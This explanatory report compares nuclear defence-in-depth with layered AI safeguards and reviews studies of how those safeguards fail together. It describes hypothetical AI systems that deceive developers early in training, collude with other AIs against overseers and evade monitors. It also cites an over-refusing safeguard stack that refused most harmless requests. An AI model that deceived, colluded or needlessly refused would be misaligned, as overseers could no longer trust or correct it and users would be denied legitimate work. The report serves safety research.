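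Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a series of layers against misuse, each meant to catch attempts that had passed the earlier ones. Bengio and colleagues cite the company's 2025 report on its safeguards as an example of the approach. Anthropic's "AI Safety Levels" are easy to confuse with INSAG's levels, but they grade how dangerous a model is. The company based them on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling pathogens.

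According to these company statements, a later layer is meant to catch what an earlier one missed. But the later layer may miss it for the same reason the earlier one did.

Some technical writers propose stricter requirements. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) treats defence in depth as a safety requirement that engineers can check, such as a rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), on systems that predict how their surroundings will change, warns against simply duplicating safeguards. It recommends that safeguards rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted sensor or learned component does not defeat them all. Of the AI documents discussed here, it is the closest to the nuclear debate, and it also acknowledges that independence will be partial.

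### AI measures beside the five levels

The table below pairs common AI measures with the INSAG levels they most resemble in purpose. The comparison is original to this report.

| INSAG-10 level | Closest AI measures | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prevent abnormal operation | Training and design: removing hazardous training data, training on human feedback, practising against attacks | Good in purpose, but developers cannot fully specify normal behaviour |
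| 2. Detect and control abnormal operation | Monitoring of requests, outputs, written reasoning and internal computations | Fairly good |
| 3. Control foreseen accidents | Safeguards against foreseen misuse: blocking weapons requests, closing accounts, restricting what an AI agent can reach | Partial, with no agreed list of accidents to control |
| 4. Control severe conditions | Emergency measures: withdrawing a model, cutting off access, pausing deployment | Weak, and nearly absent for downloadable models |
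| 5. Limit the consequences outside | Society's response: medical stockpiles, restoring computer systems from backups, public warnings | Good in purpose, but largely untested |

Developers have put most of their effort into the first three levels and less into Level 4. Safety frameworks mention restricting access or pausing deployment, but these steps work only while the developer still controls the model. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall weights once they are public. When they wrote, the best downloadable models were less than a year behind the best closed ones in capability, so this problem affects some powerful systems.

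They call current efforts at Level 5 "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are not. Some of what they include under societal resilience also belongs earlier in the sequence. Companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA, for example, are trying to stop a biological attack before it begins.

The match is weakest at Level 3, because AI has no equivalent of the design basis accidents. Developers list forbidden uses but have not agreed on which attacks a safeguard must withstand. Levels 2 and 3 also overlap, since the same filter may detect a dangerous request and block it.

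A reactor accident usually gives the crew time to act between one level and the next, but an AI model may do its damage in a single answer. If it gives someone working instructions for a weapon, withdrawing the model later will not take the instructions back. The sequence of levels fits better when an AI agent carries out a long task, because a monitor can interrupt it partway through.

### The case for layers

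The best argument for borrowing the idea is that no single AI safeguard is reliable enough to use alone, which is true however closely AI safeguards match INSAG-10's levels. Bengio and colleagues reported that sophisticated attackers could get past the safeguards of leading models about half the time when given ten attempts. Developers can train a model to suppress dangerous knowledge, but other people have restored it with fewer than 100 training examples. Human supervisors tend to trust automated systems too much, and cannot keep up with a service that has millions of users.

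Several mediocre safeguards can give good protection when they are layered. Suppose that a dangerous request gets past a model's training 1 time in 10, past an output filter 1 time in 10 and past account monitoring 1 time in 10. If the failures are independent, such a request gets past all three 1 time in 1,000. A developer who relied on one safeguard would have to cut its failure rate a hundredfold to match this. Given the attack success rates of 2025, that was much harder than adding two more imperfect safeguards.

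Bengio and colleagues, who support the argument, expect layered safeguards to help mainly with accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and less with broad social effects such as job losses. The calculation also assumes, like the one for reactors, that the layers fail independently. Dung and Mai, in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), agree that layers are better than a single safeguard, but ask whether the main AI safety techniques would fail independently.

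## The case that AI safeguards share their failures

Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, and Florian Mai, a machine learning researcher at the University of Bonn, released *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* in October 2025 and presented it at a conference in 2026. They start with the usual arithmetic for ten AI safety techniques that each fail 1 time in 10. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together 1 time in 10 billion, but if the failures are perfectly correlated, that rises to 1 time in 10, and nine of the techniques add no protection.

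Real techniques presumably fall somewhere in between, and where they fall affects which ones deserve research money. Suppose the technique in use fails 1 time in 10. If a second technique fails 1 time in 20, but only when the first also fails, the pair fails 1 time in 20. If the second technique instead fails 1 time in 5, independently of the first, the pair fails 1 time in 50, so the less reliable technique is the better addition. Dung and Mai therefore want researchers to favour techniques with unusual failure modes, often even over more reliable ones.

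### Seven techniques, seven conditions

They ran no experiments. They chose seven alignment techniques and seven failure modes, and judged by argument whether each condition gave each technique a real chance of failing. The failure modes were:

- *high cost*: developers reject a technique because it makes their systems more expensive or less capable;
- *capability jumps*: systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden leaps;
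- *early deception*: a system learns early in training to pretend that it shares human goals;
- *collusion*: AI systems that should check one another cooperate against their overseers;
- *emergent misalignment*: training on one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas;
- *hard checking*: judging an answer is about as difficult as producing it;
- *dangerous generalization*: a system behaves well in situations like those in its training and badly elsewhere.

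The table describes the techniques and counts how many of the seven conditions threaten each, according to the ratings.

| Technique | How it is meant to work | Failure modes | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | An AI rates the answers against written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which learns to do better than its flawed lessons | 6 | 0 |
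| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards it | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find the internal activity that goes with a concept such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken it | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits a hard task among weaker AIs, a stronger model learns from the combined work, and the cycle repeats | 2 | 0 |

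AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization both have six of the seven failure modes, all except high cost. Human feedback has five of those six; it avoids collusion because only people do the rating. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to a shared production process, in which all three techniques adjust a model that has already acquired most of its abilities from a large body of data. All three also need a supervisor who can recognise a good answer, so they weaken together when the work becomes too hard to judge.

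These three are also the easiest to add, so a company that starts with the easiest layers will tend to choose ones that fail together. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few failure modes, but Scientist AI would probably produce less capable systems for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to divide up every task. Dung and Mai think publicly funded projects could accept these drawbacks more easily than companies that are afraid of falling behind.

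Dangerous generalization could cause six of the seven techniques to fail. The exception is Scientist AI, which aims to build a system without goals of its own rather than train one to have good goals.

### Why debate and representation engineering make a pair

Among the techniques of moderate cost, debate and representation engineering have nearly opposite weaknesses. A system that learnt to deceive early might fool researchers who use representation engineering to study its internal activity. Debate could in theory expose it, because honest debaters can provably win under idealised assumptions, even against much stronger opponents. Debate fails if the debaters collude or the judge can no longer follow them, but representation engineering doesn't rely on debaters or a judge. According to the ratings, dangerous generalization is the only condition that clearly threatens both techniques.

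This is a good reason to study the pair, but together they would give only limited protection. Early deception would leave only debate working, and collusion would leave only representation engineering. A system that deceived its developers and also colluded with its debating partner would get past both. That combination doesn't seem far-fetched, because a system willing to do one would have much the same reasons to do the other.

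It is also uncertain whether anyone can combine representation engineering with debate. Representation engineering adjusts a model that already has its abilities, while debate assumes a system acquires abilities and good behaviour in the same process. Dung and Mai knew of no leading general-purpose model that developers had trained through debate, and they ask for research on this problem.

### How much weight the ratings can bear

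The ratings are judgements, and Dung and Mai call their own analysis exploratory. A shared failure mode means only that the same condition gives both techniques a chance of failing, which is different from a correlation between their failures. Suppose such a condition holds 1 time in 10. While it holds, each of two techniques fails half the time, and otherwise neither ever fails. Each technique then fails 1 time in 20 overall. If nothing else links their failures, both fail together 1 time in 40, compared with 1 in 400 if they were independent and 1 in 20 if they were perfectly correlated. Adding the second technique therefore halves the risk, whereas an independent one would cut it by a factor of 20. The ratings don't establish where real techniques fall between independence and perfect correlation.

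The text and the table of *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* also disagree in places. In the table, iterated amplification is not prone to early deception or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. That would give it four failure modes instead of two, and Dung and Mai recommend it partly because it has so few. For representation engineering, the table and the detailed analysis both list dangerous generalization, while the closing discussion says the technique is not prone to it. If the discussion is right, representation engineering and debate have no clear weakness in common. The text also treats capability jumps as a weakness of Scientist AI, where the table has a question mark. The text and table agree on the three cheap techniques, so the finding about them is unaffected.

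The larger limit is that Dung and Mai set aside monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, which they say are promising layers precisely because they differ so much from the techniques in the table. Most of the techniques they rated would belong to Level 1 in INSAG's scheme, the prevention of faults. Representation engineering and Scientist AI are partial exceptions, closer to Level 2, because developers can use the first to adjust a model while it runs and the second could act as a guardrail on another system. But INSAG was concerned with independence between levels, and measures within one level may share a weakness in a reactor too, as when its steel and welds come from the same bad supplier. So the paper gives good reason to doubt that more training methods of the usual kind would make prevention much stronger. It doesn't show that a monitor or an emergency shutdown would fail at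 the same time, though early deception and collusion could plausibly defeat an AI monitor too.

### What measurements show

Engineers who write safety software have faced this problem for decades. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky write in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* that nuclear plants commonly have several channels of different design, each of which reads the plant's instruments and can trigger a shutdown.

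Different channels may still fail together. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose contrast between reactors and software Ee and colleagues borrowed, tested this with John Knight by comparing programs that people had written separately from one specification. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if they failed independently, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

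Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the mathematics for two systems that look for attacks on a computer network. Let *Q*<sub>A</sub> and *Q*<sub>B</sub> be the average rates at which systems A and B miss an attack. Even if nothing links their failures on any particular attack, the probability that both miss the next one is:

*Q*<sub>A</sub> × *Q*<sub>B</sub> + covariance

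The covariance is positive when the attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. In the two-technique example, the product is 1 in 400 and the covariance is 9 in 400, so nine-tenths of the joint failures come from the shared condition. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that claims of independence are rarely correct for software. They add that, on average, programs of different design were still much more reliable together than one alone.

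AI models appear to show the same pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports a study in which Nogueira and colleagues compared programs from twelve models on 224 problems. A majority vote among five of them gave less than half the improvement it would have given if their errors had been independent. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, which is a concern for any plan to have strong models check one another.

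Yang (2026) reports the most direct test of AI safeguards in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. AI agents can delete files or publish passwords, so developers often put checks between an agent's proposed action and its execution. Yang compared a set of fixed rules that look for dangerous patterns in an action's text with AI "judges", models that read the action and give a verdict. The test used 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which should have been blocked.

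The rules missed 13.4 per cent of these 560 and one of the judges missed 10.5 per cent. Independence predicts that the two together would miss 1.4 per cent, and in fact they missed 1.3 per cent. Two judges that each missed 10.5 per cent should have missed 1.1 per cent together, but they missed 5.2 per cent. Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(typical miss rate of one layer)

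The typical rate is the geometric mean of the layers' separate rates. For the two judges, the result is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3 layers. Under the stricter of two ways of counting misses, pairs of judges amounted to 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and a judge paired with the rules to 1.9 to 2.1. Using a second judge from another company made no clear difference.

Yang also found that adding rules cut the rule set's own misses by a fifth but caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. This result is an example of what Dung and Mai had argued on theoretical grounds, that a technique's reliability on its own is a poor guide to what it adds to other techniques.

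The results for the rules should be read with some caution. Yang detected no correlation between rules and judges but could not establish independence. In an area for which nobody had written rules, the rule set missed 53 per cent of the dangerous actions. On test cases from another team, the pairs of rules and judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The experiment also did not include anyone trying to get past the safeguards.

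### An adversary can choose the weak point

Unlike floodwater, which reaches a basement because it is low, an attacker targets the basement because it houses the switchgear. Similarly, someone who understands several AI safeguards can look for a case that all of them miss, even if that case is rare in ordinary use. Correlations between the safeguards' failures on ordinary cases are therefore a poor guide to the risk, because the attacker decides which cases occur.

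The blogger OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, argues that a sufficiently capable adversary may get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort, so one very secure layer would be better. In AI safety, that adversary may be a hostile state or the AI system itself. An earlier essay, *ai safety mindset*, last updated in 2017, compares designing a system smarter than its makers to computer security, where defenders must expect opponents to look for any flaw.

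Dung and Mai consider early deception and collusion, which are both ways for a system to work against its overseers, but they treat each as a condition that is either present or absent. An intelligent adversary could bring about several conditions at once, and do so when the remaining safeguard is weakest.

Even an attacker without much intelligence can succeed through persistence. If three independent safeguards together let through 1 dangerous request in 1,000, someone who makes 1,000 unrelated attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a stack of seven safeguards under deliberate attack. They found that the safeguards were not independent and that results for single layers made the stack look safer than it was.

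The stack also refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that none of the seven safeguards refused when used alone. The main test used an older and fairly small model, and every safeguard had to approve a request, so a commercial service would probably do better. Still, the 23 extra refusals are the kind of unplanned interaction that Charles Perrow expected from added safeguards.

### What layers can still do

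One reply is that layers can make attacks harder even when they cannot stop every attack. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the internet's thirteen root servers, the machines at the top of its address system. Attacking the buildings of all thirteen would take nearly thirteen times the effort of attacking one. If all the servers had the same software flaw, an attacker who could exploit it on one could attack the other twelve with almost no extra effort. So the number of layers matters less than whether an attacker has to solve a new problem at each one.

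OscarD accepts that even a layer that fails may delay an attacker or raise an alarm. This is a strong reply when a developer can close an account after a few suspicious requests, because the attacker never gets 1,000 attempts. It doesn't help with a model that people have downloaded and can test in private for as long as they like.

A commenter on OscarD's post, zeshen, objected that safety engineers add a second barrier because even a good one sometimes fails, not because they have chosen many weak barriers over one strong one. OscarD answered that budgets are limited, so every extra layer takes resources from the others. INSAG's rule that emergency measures may not excuse poor design guards against weakening one layer for the sake of another, but no regulator enforces an equivalent rule on AI developers. OscarD would prefer a single strong argument that a very capable system is safe, but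 admits that such arguments are hard to find and may be flawed.

The most promising reply is that designers can deliberately choose safeguards with different weaknesses. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish this from merely separating design teams, which would still face the same difficulties. In what they call tailored diversity, each layer is strongest against the threats most likely to get through the others. The covariance in their formula can then be negative, which means the layers are less likely to fail together than if they were independent. Combining fixed rules with an AI judge is a modest example, and combining debate with representation engineering would be a more ambitious one.

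An adversary will look for whatever weaknesses remain, so designers would have to test the combined layers against people trying to defeat them, and repeat the tests as attackers learn. Designers can do this for filters and monitors by running them against thousands of trial cases. Testing is much harder for the training techniques that Dung and Mai rated, because a model that had learnt to deceive its developers might behave well in the test.
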